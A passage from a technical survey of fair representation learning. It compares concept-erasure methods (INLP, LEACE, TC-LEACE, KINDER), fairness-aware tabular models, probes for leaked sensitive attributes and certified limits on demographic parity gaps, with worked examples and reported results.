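FFVAE requires a list of every sensitive attribute before training, and the language-model modules in the previous section can handle a new attribute only after more training inside the model. Two other approaches can handle attributes that nobody considered when training the encoder. Concept erasure transforms the trained encoder's output without changing the encoder. The other approach trains one model on so many different sensitive attributes that a user can specify a new one when requesting a prediction.

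### Erasing one direction at a time

To erase an attribute, the owner needs a sample of vectors from the encoder and the attribute label for each of them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), repeats two steps. It first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Such a classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so it depends on only one direction in the space, that of its weights w. INLP then removes this direction from every vector x:

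x′ = x − w·(w·x)/‖w‖².

The classifier's total for x′ is always zero, so it can no longer tell the groups apart. A new classifier may still find another direction that separates them, so INLP repeats both steps until linear classifiers do no better than guessing the larger group.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 words that lean most toward "he" and the 7,500 that lean most toward "she". A linear classifier told the two sets apart with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left the classifier at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Much of the gender information therefore lies in directions that people wouldn't think to list.

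The next experiment used BERT's vectors to predict each person's profession in a version of the biographies dataset from the previous section. INLP trained 300 classifiers, each of which can remove one dimension from the vectors. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the task and the attribute are related. In a set of tweets with equal numbers of happy and sad messages, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English. At 50%, erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy only from 76% to 75%. At 80%, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%, while the gap in true positive rates between dialects fell from 0.45 to 0.15.

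### Equal averages

INLP has to search for directions to remove because it doesn't use the exact condition for hiding an attribute from linear classifiers. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that linear classifiers can't predict the attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

One half of the proof shows that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess when the groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing each person's output with their group's average never raises the loss. If the average vectors are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same output, which is a constant guess. The other half shows that if the average vectors differ, tilting the weights slightly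 toward the difference gives a lower loss than any constant guess.

With two groups, the owner can therefore find the direction to remove by subtracting one average from the other. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this mean projection. A single projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed other relations between words less. INLP did better on a test of how strongly names are associated with careers and other themes.

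LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, is the linear transformation that equalizes the averages while moving the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, write δ for the difference between their average vectors, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula is

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

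Each vector moves along δ. How far it moves depends on the whole vector, because Σ⁻¹ takes the correlations between coordinates into account.

The table applies the three methods to four people whose vectors have two coordinates.

| Person | Group | Original | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
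| 3 | 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

In the original vectors, the first coordinate minus the second is −1 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1, so a linear classifier separates the groups perfectly. INLP first removes that direction, but the two groups' averages still differ, and a new classifier can get three of the four people right. A second round removes the only direction left and maps everyone to (0, 0).

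Mean projection deletes the first coordinate, since the groups' original averages, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), differ only there. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second. Both methods make the groups identical. The average squared distance people move is 3 with two rounds of INLP, 2 with mean projection and 1 with LEACE.

Mean projection and LEACE discard the same information, because both remove only the direction δ. LEACE's smaller change therefore matters more for classifiers already in use than for a vendor who trains a new one. With more than two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction fewer than there are groups. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds without finishing the erasure.

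### What a nonlinear probe still finds

Groups can have equal average codes and still be distinguishable, which is the same gap as in LFR's parity proof. In the earlier MMD example, one group has codes 0 and 1 and the other has code 0.5. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and a nonlinear probe can still identify everyone's group.

After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to their word vectors, a linear classifier could only guess at gender, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy.

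*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on four modern image encoders and 85 pairs of a task and an attribute from CelebA. On the images used to compute the erasure, a linear probe for the attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, because averages estimated from a sample differ slightly from the true ones, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. So LEACE barely protects the attribute from a vendor with an ordinary neural network.

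Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

### Choosing the criterion after training

LEACE equalizes averages over everyone, which is a linear version of demographic parity, but it does less to equalize error rates. In the biographies, Belrose and colleagues used it to reduce the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. A vendor would train on the erased vectors, so 0.158 is the relevant gap for a release.

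He et al. prove that the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds described earlier also applies to erasure. Suppose that in both groups a linear score averages 1 for people who will repay and 0 for people who won't, and that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 will repay. The groups' average scores are then 0.6 and 0.4. LEACE makes them equal, for example by lowering every score in group 0 by 0.1 and raising every score in group 1 by the same amount. People who will repay then average 0.9 in group 0 and 1.1 in group 1. If the outcome and the attribute are associated, no transformation can equalize the groups' averages both overall and within each outcome and still let a linear classifier predict the outcome.

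An owner who prefers equal treatment among people with the same outcome can use their variant, TC-LEACE, which equalizes the groups' averages within each outcome. When the outcome and attribute are both yes-or-no, it removes at most two directions. He and colleagues tried it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals a past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives AUC on new images for one encoder, RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on X-rays.

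| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, probe that also knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Neither TC-LEACE nor LEACE hid the tube well from someone who knows the diagnosis, and they performed about the same. TC-LEACE did keep most of the linear classifier's accuracy. On the CelebA pairs, where most associations are weak, TC-LEACE had a small advantage that didn't pass the statistical test He and colleagues had fixed in advance.

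Erasure therefore lets the owner choose both the attribute and the fairness criterion after training, at least for linear classifiers. But TC-LEACE needs outcome labels, so the owner must know the vendor's task by the time of release.

### Erasing in a random-feature space

To protect against nonlinear classifiers, one can equalize averages of nonlinear features instead of the coordinates themselves. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, do this in three steps:

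1. Turn each vector z into M random Fourier features, the cosines that VFAE also uses to approximate its MMD penalty.
2. Compute each group's average in this new space, which the paper calls the group's prototype, and find the directions in which the prototypes differ.
3. Project every feature vector onto the space orthogonal to those directions.

The result is a longer vector that replaces z. A linear direction in the new space is a nonlinear function of z, so the projection can remove patterns that LEACE misses. In the example with codes 0, 0.5 and 1, cosines of the code generally differ on average between the two groups, and KINDER removes that difference. Higher-order versions also equalize the groups' covariances and further statistics.

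KINDER equalizes a chosen list of statistics across groups. Full independence follows only if those statistics determine each group's whole distribution, or if each group's data is a linear transformation and shift of the same underlying data. Mogharabin and colleagues stress that their guarantee concerns the representation itself and not a family of classifiers, but these conditions make the difference smaller than they suggest.

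Their measurements show that much of the dependence on the attribute can remain after projection. On Moji, a set of tweets labeled for sentiment, they measured this dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion and set the level before projection to 1. The first-order version removed one direction and left 0.975. It also left 99.8% of the measured gap between the groups' averages, which is hard to explain, since its purpose is to remove that gap. The third-order version removed four directions and left 0.433, but it changed the vectors by 54% of their size.

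The biographies allow a comparison with the linear methods. The figures are averages over three runs on BERT's vectors. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and the table shows it for whichever group scores lower.

| | Accuracy | F1, worse-off group | Typical gap in true positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing erased | 80.1% | 66.4% | 0.196 |
| INLP | 79.0% | 66.9% | 0.147 |
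| LEACE | 79.4% | 67.1% | 0.130 |
| KINDER | 82.1% | 71.7% | 0.143 |

KINDER is the most accurate, even more accurate than BERT with nothing erased, but LEACE has the smallest gap. Part of KINDER's gain in accuracy probably comes from the random features, which let a linear classifier use nonlinear patterns, rather than from the erasure.

KINDER can also be built into a network during training. That version keeps accuracy best on other datasets, but the owner must choose the attribute before training. With a frozen model, KINDER did about as well as LEACE on a task from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Over three runs, accuracy was 78.8% for KINDER and 77.8% for LEACE. Average accuracy for the worst-off subgroup was 57.6% for KINDER, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 56.1% for LEACE.

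### Erasing several attributes in turn

Unlike the modules in the previous section, successive linear erasures cannot undo one another. If men and women have the same average vector, their averages stay equal after any linear transformation, including the one that erases race. So on the data used to compute the erasures, linear classifiers still cannot recover gender after the owner has also erased race and age.

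Erasing attributes in turn protects only one attribute at a time. If the four subgroups are equally large, the matching bit from the first section has the same average in every group, so this erasure leaves it untouched. A vendor can still use the bit to treat people differently depending on whether their two attributes match. The owner can avoid this by erasing subgroup membership instead. For five yes-or-no attributes, this removes up to 31 directions instead of 5. That loss is usually acceptable because many encoders output 768 coordinates, but every subgroup needs enough labeled people to estimate its average.

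Mogharabin and colleagues erased gender, race and age in turn from a model trained on MIMIC-IV and measured the effects. The gap in the table is the average of the differences between the best-off and worst-off subgroups in positive rates, true positive rates, equalized odds and accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Gap between subgroups | Accuracy for the worst-off subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing erased | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
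| INLP | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| LEACE | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| KINDER, new linear classifier | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| KINDER, model's own classifier | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

LEACE made the subgroups much less equal, even though the gap for gender alone fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Most of the lost accuracy may come from replacing the model's own classifier with a new one. F1 rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44 for LEACE, so the new classifier probably flags more patients and hasn't simply lost information.

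The subgroup figures are fragile. In a separate test that erased the attributes jointly, the version of KINDER with the model's own classifier had a smaller subgroup gap than the untreated model (44.8 points compared with 46.6), but over three runs its gap was larger (72.2 compared with 70.8). For one version of KINDER, accuracy for the worst-off subgroup was exactly 63.64% in all three runs. That equals 7 out of 11, which suggests that the result depends on very few patients.

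### How much shared signal to remove

Erasing an attribute completely can greatly reduce performance on the task. On Communities and Crime, the neighborhood data that Creager and colleagues also used, Mogharabin and colleagues found that a network explained 64% of the variation in crime rates before LEACE erased race and 12% afterward.

Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, let the owner remove less. They use a statistical technique called sufficient dimension reduction to find the directions that contain all of a vector's information about the outcome, then those that contain all of its information about the attribute. Some directions contain information about both. For a lender, payment record might predict only repayment, neighborhood only the group, and income both.

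The method first keeps only the directions that matter for the outcome, here the payment record, but not for the attribute. It then adds the shared directions back one at a time, starting with those most informative about both the outcome and the attribute. Shi and colleagues prove that the best possible prediction error never rises as directions return. They suggest considering only the versions that keep at least 95% of the full data's validation accuracy, and picking the one with the smallest ΔDP. The owner can set the strength of removal after training by choosing how many shared directions to add back, and each of these directions can be inspected.

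Shi and colleagues also state that predictions are independent of the attribute when no shared direction has been restored, but this requires the directions kept to be independent of those removed. The table of four people is a counterexample. The group depends only on the difference between the two coordinates, so a task that depends only on their sum shares no direction with the group, and the method would keep the sum. But the sum is 1 and −3 in group 0, and 3 and −1 in group 1, which still identifies the group for three people out of four. An owner therefore can't assume the starting point is fair without testing it.

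### Naming the attribute at prediction time

Erasure requires a separate calculation for each attribute. With FairTFM, the tabular model of Kenfack and colleagues from the first section, the user only has to mark a column in the context, the set of rows whose outcomes are known.

Pretraining used 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows and 6 features. For each table:

1. The program removes a random column and calls it the sensitive attribute. If the column is continuous, the program cuts it into groups at random points.
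2. It splits the rows into a context and a set of query rows. The model sees the outcome and the attribute for the context rows only.
3. One output head predicts the outcomes of the query rows, and another predicts their attribute.
4. A gradient reversal layer, the device described in the section on LAFTR, trains the shared network to make the second prediction fail.

Adversarial training on random columns doesn't have to damage every kind of information, because a column that is sensitive in one table is an ordinary feature in another. The network can do well across tables only by inferring from the context which column is sensitive and suppressing that column and its proxies. When a bank later marks gender as sensitive in its context rows, gender takes the place of the random column used in training. The bank doesn't need to know the gender of the applicants it is predicting for.

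Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. They combined five outcomes, such as an income above $50,000 or a commute longer than 20 minutes, with three sensitive attributes (gender, age and race) and eight states. The "odds gap" in the table is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading tabular model with no fairness training, and XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees.

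| | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in positive rates | Odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

Compared with TabPFNv2.5, FairTFM reduced the gaps by 32% to 75%, depending on λ and the criterion, and lowered accuracy by 5.3% to 10.6%. Kenfack and colleagues report a 2–11% loss of accuracy, but the 2% comes from the comparison with XGBoost, which is less accurate than TabPFNv2.5.

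Some of the lost accuracy comes from FairTFM's deliberately small network rather than from its fairness components. A better comparison is with the same network pretrained in the same way without those components. On ten of the tasks, that network and FairTFM with λ at 0.7 ended with very similar accuracy, and FairTFM had smaller gaps throughout training.

The results held on 12 further tasks from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Diabetes, CelebA's labels and a law school dataset. The gap in positive rates fell from 0.097 with TabPFNv2.5 to 0.049 with FairTFM at λ = 0.7 and 0.011 at λ = 25, while accuracy fell from 0.793 to 0.752 and 0.708. Kenfack and colleagues also retrained XGBoost under fairness constraints for each task. Its smallest average gap was 0.062, with an accuracy of 0.777, so it was less fair but more accurate than FairTFM at either setting. Retraining XGBoost took 1,188 training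 runs, while FairTFM needed none.

FairPFN (Robertson et al., 2025) was the first tabular model to include fairness in pretraining. It aims for a causal criterion, that a prediction would be the same if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. It has the smallest gap in positive rates on the census tasks but the lowest AUC in the table, and users can't adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy. On the 12 other tasks, FairTFM with λ at 10 was about as accurate as FairPFN, with about half the gap (0.021 versus 0.045).

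Kenfack and colleagues tested whether the model suppresses the attribute internally by probing its vectors on income prediction in Alabama. A probe predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 0.783 from the original features, 0.746 from the network without fairness training, and 0.542 from FairTFM with λ at 25. They also report that the outcome stayed predictable, with an AUC of 0.805 compared with 0.834 from the original features, but the 0.805 is for a different model, with λ at 0.7.

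Pretraining fixes the strength of removal and largely settles the fairness criterion. The second head predicts the attribute without seeing the outcome, which pushes the model toward demographic parity. Kenfack and colleagues, however, define a fair representation as one that is independent of the attribute given the outcome, which is the condition for equalized odds. Each of the 132 tasks marks a single attribute, so it is unknown how well the model would protect subgroups.

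### When nobody records the attribute

Erasure and FairTFM both need attribute labels for some people. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether an encoder trained without any attribute labels can improve fairness by putting each independent factor in its own coordinate. A classifier for one factor could then ignore the coordinates that hold the others.

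A classifier can be unfair even if the outcome and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose both are independent coin flips, and an image shows a mark only when both are 1. The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" only when the mark is there, so it predicts "yes" for half of the people with the attribute and for nobody without it. No encoder could repair this case, because the image doesn't show the outcome for people without the attribute. An encoder can help when the image contains that information but mixes it with information about the attribute.

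Locatello and colleagues analyzed 12,600 encoders, trained with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets, and more than 90,000 classifiers built on them. For each pair of factors, they treated one as the outcome and the other as the sensitive attribute, and measured how far the predictions for each group differed from the predictions for everyone. On five datasets, this difference reached 0.15 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For five of the six disentanglement scores, encoders with higher scores tended to be fairer on all seven datasets.

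The correlation between disentanglement and fairness is encouraging but hard to use, because computing a disentanglement score requires the true factors, including the attribute that nobody recorded. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, a 2020 follow-up, trains encoders on pairs of images that share most of their factors. The encoders' reconstruction loss tracks unfairness as closely as the disentanglement scores do, so an owner can use this loss to pick a fair encoder without seeing the attribute.

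Both studies assume that the outcome and the attribute are independent, which is rarely true where fairness matters. In Creager and colleagues' DSprites experiment, where shape was correlated with position, the unsupervised methods lowered ΔDP much less than FFVAE, which had labels for shape.

### Which labels, and when

| | To train the encoder | To remove an attribute later | For each new person |
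| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFVAE | Every attribute on the list | None | None |
| Post-hoc modules | Outcome | Attribute and outcome | None |
| INLP, LEACE, and KINDER on a frozen encoder | None | Attribute, for a sample of people | None |
| TC-LEACE and subspace decomposition | None | Attribute and outcome, for a sample | None |
| FairTFM | None, since the tables are synthetic | Attribute and outcome, for the context rows | None |
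| Unsupervised disentanglement | None | Attribute, to find the coordinate to delete | None |

Sample size also matters. He et al. show that the squared difference left between the groups' averages on new data grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks as the sample grows. In the X-rays, the vectors had 768 coordinates, but only about 100 of the images used to compute the erasure showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Among new images without a collapsed lung, a linear probe still detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE (AUC 0.651) than after ordinary LEACE (0.608).

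## How can one tell whether an attribute is really gone?

An owner can test a finished representation by training a classifier on it for some task and measuring the gap between the groups' positive rates. The owner can also train a probe to predict the attribute from the representation. The gap can be small even when a probe can still predict the attribute.

### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

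In the divided town, 80 of the 100 people in group 0 live in the east, compared with 20 of the 100 in group 1. Suppose half of each group in each neighborhood paid past debts on time, and the representation holds one bit for payment and one for neighborhood.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | ΔDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lender approves people who paid | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A lender approves people in the east | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |

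An owner who tests only the first lender will conclude that the representation is fair. But a probe can correctly guess the group from the neighborhood for 80% of the people, so an owner who runs the probe will know that the second lender could be a problem.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found the same pattern in chest X-rays. They predicted two conditions, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and made the base rates differ by removing half of the women who had each condition. They then trained encoders to remove sex and ran five probes, including decision trees and neural networks.

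| | ΔDP before removal | ΔDP after | Best probe's AUC before | Best probe's AUC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The AUC shows how much a vendor could discriminate. If no cutoff on the probe's score separates the groups' positive rates by more than d, the AUC is at most ½ + d − d²/2. Solving for d gives

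d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.64 therefore means that some cutoff gives a ΔDP of at least 0.15, even though the disease classifier's ΔDP is 0.01.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) suggests why methods can look fair without removing the attribute. When the outcome and the attribute are correlated, a weak classifier has a small demographic parity gap (ΔDP) simply because it is weak. For example, if error rates are equal across groups, halving the difference between the true and false positive rates also halves ΔDP. A method can therefore lower ΔDP by making the outcome harder to predict.

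### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe that predicts the attribute for new people proves leakage, but a failed probe shows only that one type of classifier, trained on one dataset, didn't find any. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies the vectors that language models produce from medical records, warns that results depend on the probe's capacity and don't rule out stronger adversaries.

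A linear probe can miss information about an attribute that a nonlinear probe finds. FairSplit keeps some coordinates for the classifier and drops the rest. On frozen image features, linear probes predicted the attribute from the kept coordinates with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. But when Shkabrii and colleagues also trained a small neural network as a probe, it recovered the attribute in every setting. Kenfack and colleagues report a probe AUC of 0.542 for FairTFM, but they used only linear probes, so a nonlinear probe might do better.

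Linear erasure guarantees that a linear probe fails on the data used to compute the erasure. He and colleagues point out that testing on the same data therefore provides no evidence that a probe would fail on new people.

The vendor may also have information that the probe lacks. In the chest-tube data, someone who knows only whether a patient has a collapsed lung can predict the tube with an AUC of about 0.885. An auditor might approve a release if a probe on the vectors does no better than that. After LEACE, the probe did worse, so the release passed. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube. The audit missed this because it mostly compared patients with different diagnoses.

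The warning by Chouldechova and Roth about vendors with stronger models also applies to auditors and regulators who have to certify a representation.

### Eight methods against an automated search

To make the probe as strong as they could, Cerrato and colleagues used automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of models and settings and keeps the best. They tested eight methods on six datasets: COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and census income data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because the software predicted race there much better than linear models did, which suggests a complex relationship between race and the other features.

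For each method and dataset, they did the following on 15 random splits of the data:

1. Try 100 settings, each with three-fold cross-validation, and keep the one that predicts the outcome best without any fairness penalty.
2. Retrain the model with the fairness weight γ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The loss is (1 − γ) times the prediction loss plus γ times the fairness loss.
3. Take the vectors from the second-to-last layer and run an automated search for the best predictor of the sensitive attribute, then test it on held-out people.

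Cerrato and colleagues report about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated fits. Their procedure gives 8 × 6 × 15 = 720 combinations, each with 300 tuning fits and 11 final fits, for a total of 223,920. There are only 7,920 final models to search, so the 110,000 automated fits are probably the individual models tried during those searches, about 14 per search.

On the test of decisions, most methods performed about equally well, and raising γ made decisions fairer. The test of prediction separated them sharply.

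| Method | How it removes the attribute | Output of the encoder | Attribute at high γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VFAE | MMD penalty | Random | Close to guessing |
| ICVAE | Limit on mutual information | Random | Close to guessing |
| BinaryMI | Mutual information computed from bits | Random bits | Close to guessing |
| DetBinaryMI | Same as BinaryMI | Rounded, not random | Close to guessing |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Deterministic | Often recoverable |
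| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Deterministic | Often recoverable |
| NVP | Moves the attribute into one coordinate and sets it to zero | Deterministic | Often recoverable |
| LFR | Prototypes | Deterministic in this test | Often recoverable |

A deterministic encoder always gives the same record the same vector. For the last four methods, the search predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all values of γ. For example, DebiasClassifier made fair decisions on COMPAS, but its vectors still revealed ethnicity.

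Two comparisons help explain the difference. VFAE and Deep Domain Confusion both use an MMD penalty, but only VFAE adds noise. BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI differ only in whether their bits are random, and both hid the attribute, so rounding can hide it without noise. The LFR result may depend on the software. Cerrato and colleagues interpreted the original method as random, but the AIF360 version they used always returned the same continuous vector for a given record.

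The experiment has two weaknesses. Tuning ignored fairness, so settings that affect removal, such as the adversary's size, may have been poor. Also, at γ = 1 the loss doesn't depend on prediction accuracy at all, so an encoder can hide the attribute by giving everyone the same vector. Removing the attribute at that setting is therefore weak evidence that the method works, although failing to remove it is surprising.

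### Does a deterministic network keep everything?

Cerrato and colleagues explain the results with a theorem. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each coordinate. Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, are one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem states that if every layer uses such a function and the network is deterministic, then

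I(Zⁱ; A) = I(X; A) for every layer i.

The proof assumes that each layer is a one-to-one function of the record X. X and the vector Zⁱ therefore determine each other and carry the same information about the attribute A. Under this assumption, fairness training cannot remove any of that information.

The proof has a gap, because a layer that reduces the number of dimensions isn't one-to-one, whatever its activation function. In the town, a record has the features "east" and "paid", and a layer with one output computes w₁·east + w₂·paid. With weights (0, 1), the output equals "paid", so the layer merges the two neighborhoods and keeps the payment information, as a fair encoder should.

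However, those weights are rare, because the four values are all different unless one weight is zero, the weights are equal, or one is the negative of the other. More generally, two different records collide only if the weight matrix maps their difference to zero, which almost no matrix does. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs of records, so almost every matrix keeps every pair apart. The theorem is therefore true for almost all networks on any finite set of records, if the computer stores numbers exactly.

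Fairness training can approach the exceptional weights without reaching them. Suppose it ends at (0.000001, 1).

| East | Paid | Released value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000001 |

The representation still contains the full neighborhood, and a decision tree with enough precision could recover it. A logistic regression would probably fail to detect it, because a difference of a millionth of a unit hardly changes its score. Rounding to three decimals removes the neighborhood completely and keeps the payment record, which is why the theorem does not apply to rounded encoders.

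With continuous features, the information itself can nearly disappear. If "paid" were a Gaussian score and one neighborhood's scores were shifted by a millionth of a standard deviation, ΔDP could be at most 0.0000004. The original record would still reveal the neighborhood perfectly, so the equation in the theorem would be false.

Even on a finite dataset, vectors can distinguish every record without revealing an attribute. If every person in a sample has a unique vector, a table matching vectors to groups identifies each person's group, but it can't identify the group of anyone outside the sample. The theorem also covers the network's final output, so by its logic a single repayment score with enough decimals contains everything the record reveals about race.

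Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that classifiers may find the attribute harder to predict as the groups' vectors move closer together, and that computers round numbers. They also exempt ReLU from the theorem, since this common activation function merges different inputs by turning every negative input into zero. But when they replaced tanh with ReLU in DebiasClassifier, the search still recovered the attribute, at a level that hardly changed with γ. So the theorem can't fully explain the leakage. Incomplete training is at least as likely a cause, and the experiment is better evidence against these methods than for the theorem.

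The theorem also does not always apply to encoders that receive the attribute as an input. For example, the encoder in the section on LAFTR that flips both signs for group 1 is one-to-one within each group but gives people from different groups the same vector.

### Certificates for encoders with few outputs

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the ΔDP of any classifier trained on the representation. LAFTR's bound has this form, but its value depends on the best possible adversary, which nobody can compute for an ordinary neural network. In *FARE*, the encoder can output only a limited number of values, called cells, so the best adversary is easy to find. For each cell, this adversary guesses the group in which that cell is more common.

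For the lender's three-valued representation in the section on LAFTR, adding the larger of the two groups' shares for each value and subtracting 1 gives 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.24. This is the same limit as before, found without training a probe.

In practice, the owner has only a sample of people, so the shares are estimates. FARE adds margins for error in its estimates of the sizes of the two groups, the mix of groups in each cell, and the share of people in each cell. The allowed chances of error are 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, respectively, with the 4% divided among the cells. They total 5%, so the final limit, T*, holds with 95% confidence.

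Dividing the data into cells means that a tight limit on the gap requires a large sample. Suppose there are two equally large groups and six cells, and every cell has equal numbers from both groups in the sample. The true gap may be zero, but with 1,000 sampled people per cell, the margin of error for the mix of groups alone gives a limit of about 0.09. The limit falls to about 0.03 with 10,000 people per cell and about 0.01 with 100,000.

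FARE's encoder is a decision tree. FARE chooses each split to separate people with different outcomes while keeping the groups mixed, and a weight sets the balance between the two aims. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same vector, made from typical feature values in that leaf. In a tree for predicting income, one leaf held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

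The table shows how the number of cells affects the results for two settings of the tree.

| Most cells allowed | Fairer setting: accuracy | Measured ΔDP | Certificate T* | More accurate setting: accuracy | Measured ΔDP | Certificate T* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

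Using more cells improves accuracy but weakens the certificate. The accuracy of FARE's most accurate trees came within about 1.5 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the original data.

On Heritage Health, with age as the sensitive attribute, one tree gave 79.3% accuracy, a measured ΔDP of 0.262 and a certified upper bound on ΔDP of 0.391. *FARE* reports training 24 more classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had a ΔDP below 0.391.

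A certificate can be much larger than the gap a particular vendor produces. When classifiers used FARE's vectors to predict five medical conditions that were not part of training, the measured gap could be reduced to 0.05 for each condition, but the certificates for those encoders ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. An owner who needs to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 can't do so with any of these certificates, even though the measured gaps can be below that limit.

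The certificate holds for any classifier the vendor trains and any data distribution, provided that the sample is drawn at random from the population the vendor will use and the vendor has only the released vectors. *FARE* excludes LFR because LFR assigns people to prototypes at random. But the proof needs only independent samples of the released value and the group, so it should also work for LFR if the owner draws one prototype for each person and releases only that.

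### A limit chosen before training

An owner using FARE learns the limit after training. FRG, a method by Luo and colleagues that retests a finished encoder on held-out data, lets the owner choose the limit ε and the acceptable chance of error δ in advance.

| | FARE | FRG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | With 95% confidence, no classifier has a ΔDP above T* | With probability at least 1 − δ, FRG doesn't return an encoder that allows a ΔDP above ε |
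| Encoder's output | A limited number of values | Any vector |
| Best adversary | Calculated from the cells | Approximated by a trained network |
| Statistical assumptions | Independent samples | Independent samples, and enough of them for averages to be roughly Gaussian |
| If the encoder is too unfair | The certificate is large | FRG returns nothing |

FRG runs the adversary on the held-out people, pairs people from the two groups, and averages the difference in the adversary's predictions across pairs. It then uses a t-test, a standard way to put a margin of error on an average, to compute an upper limit on the gap between the groups.

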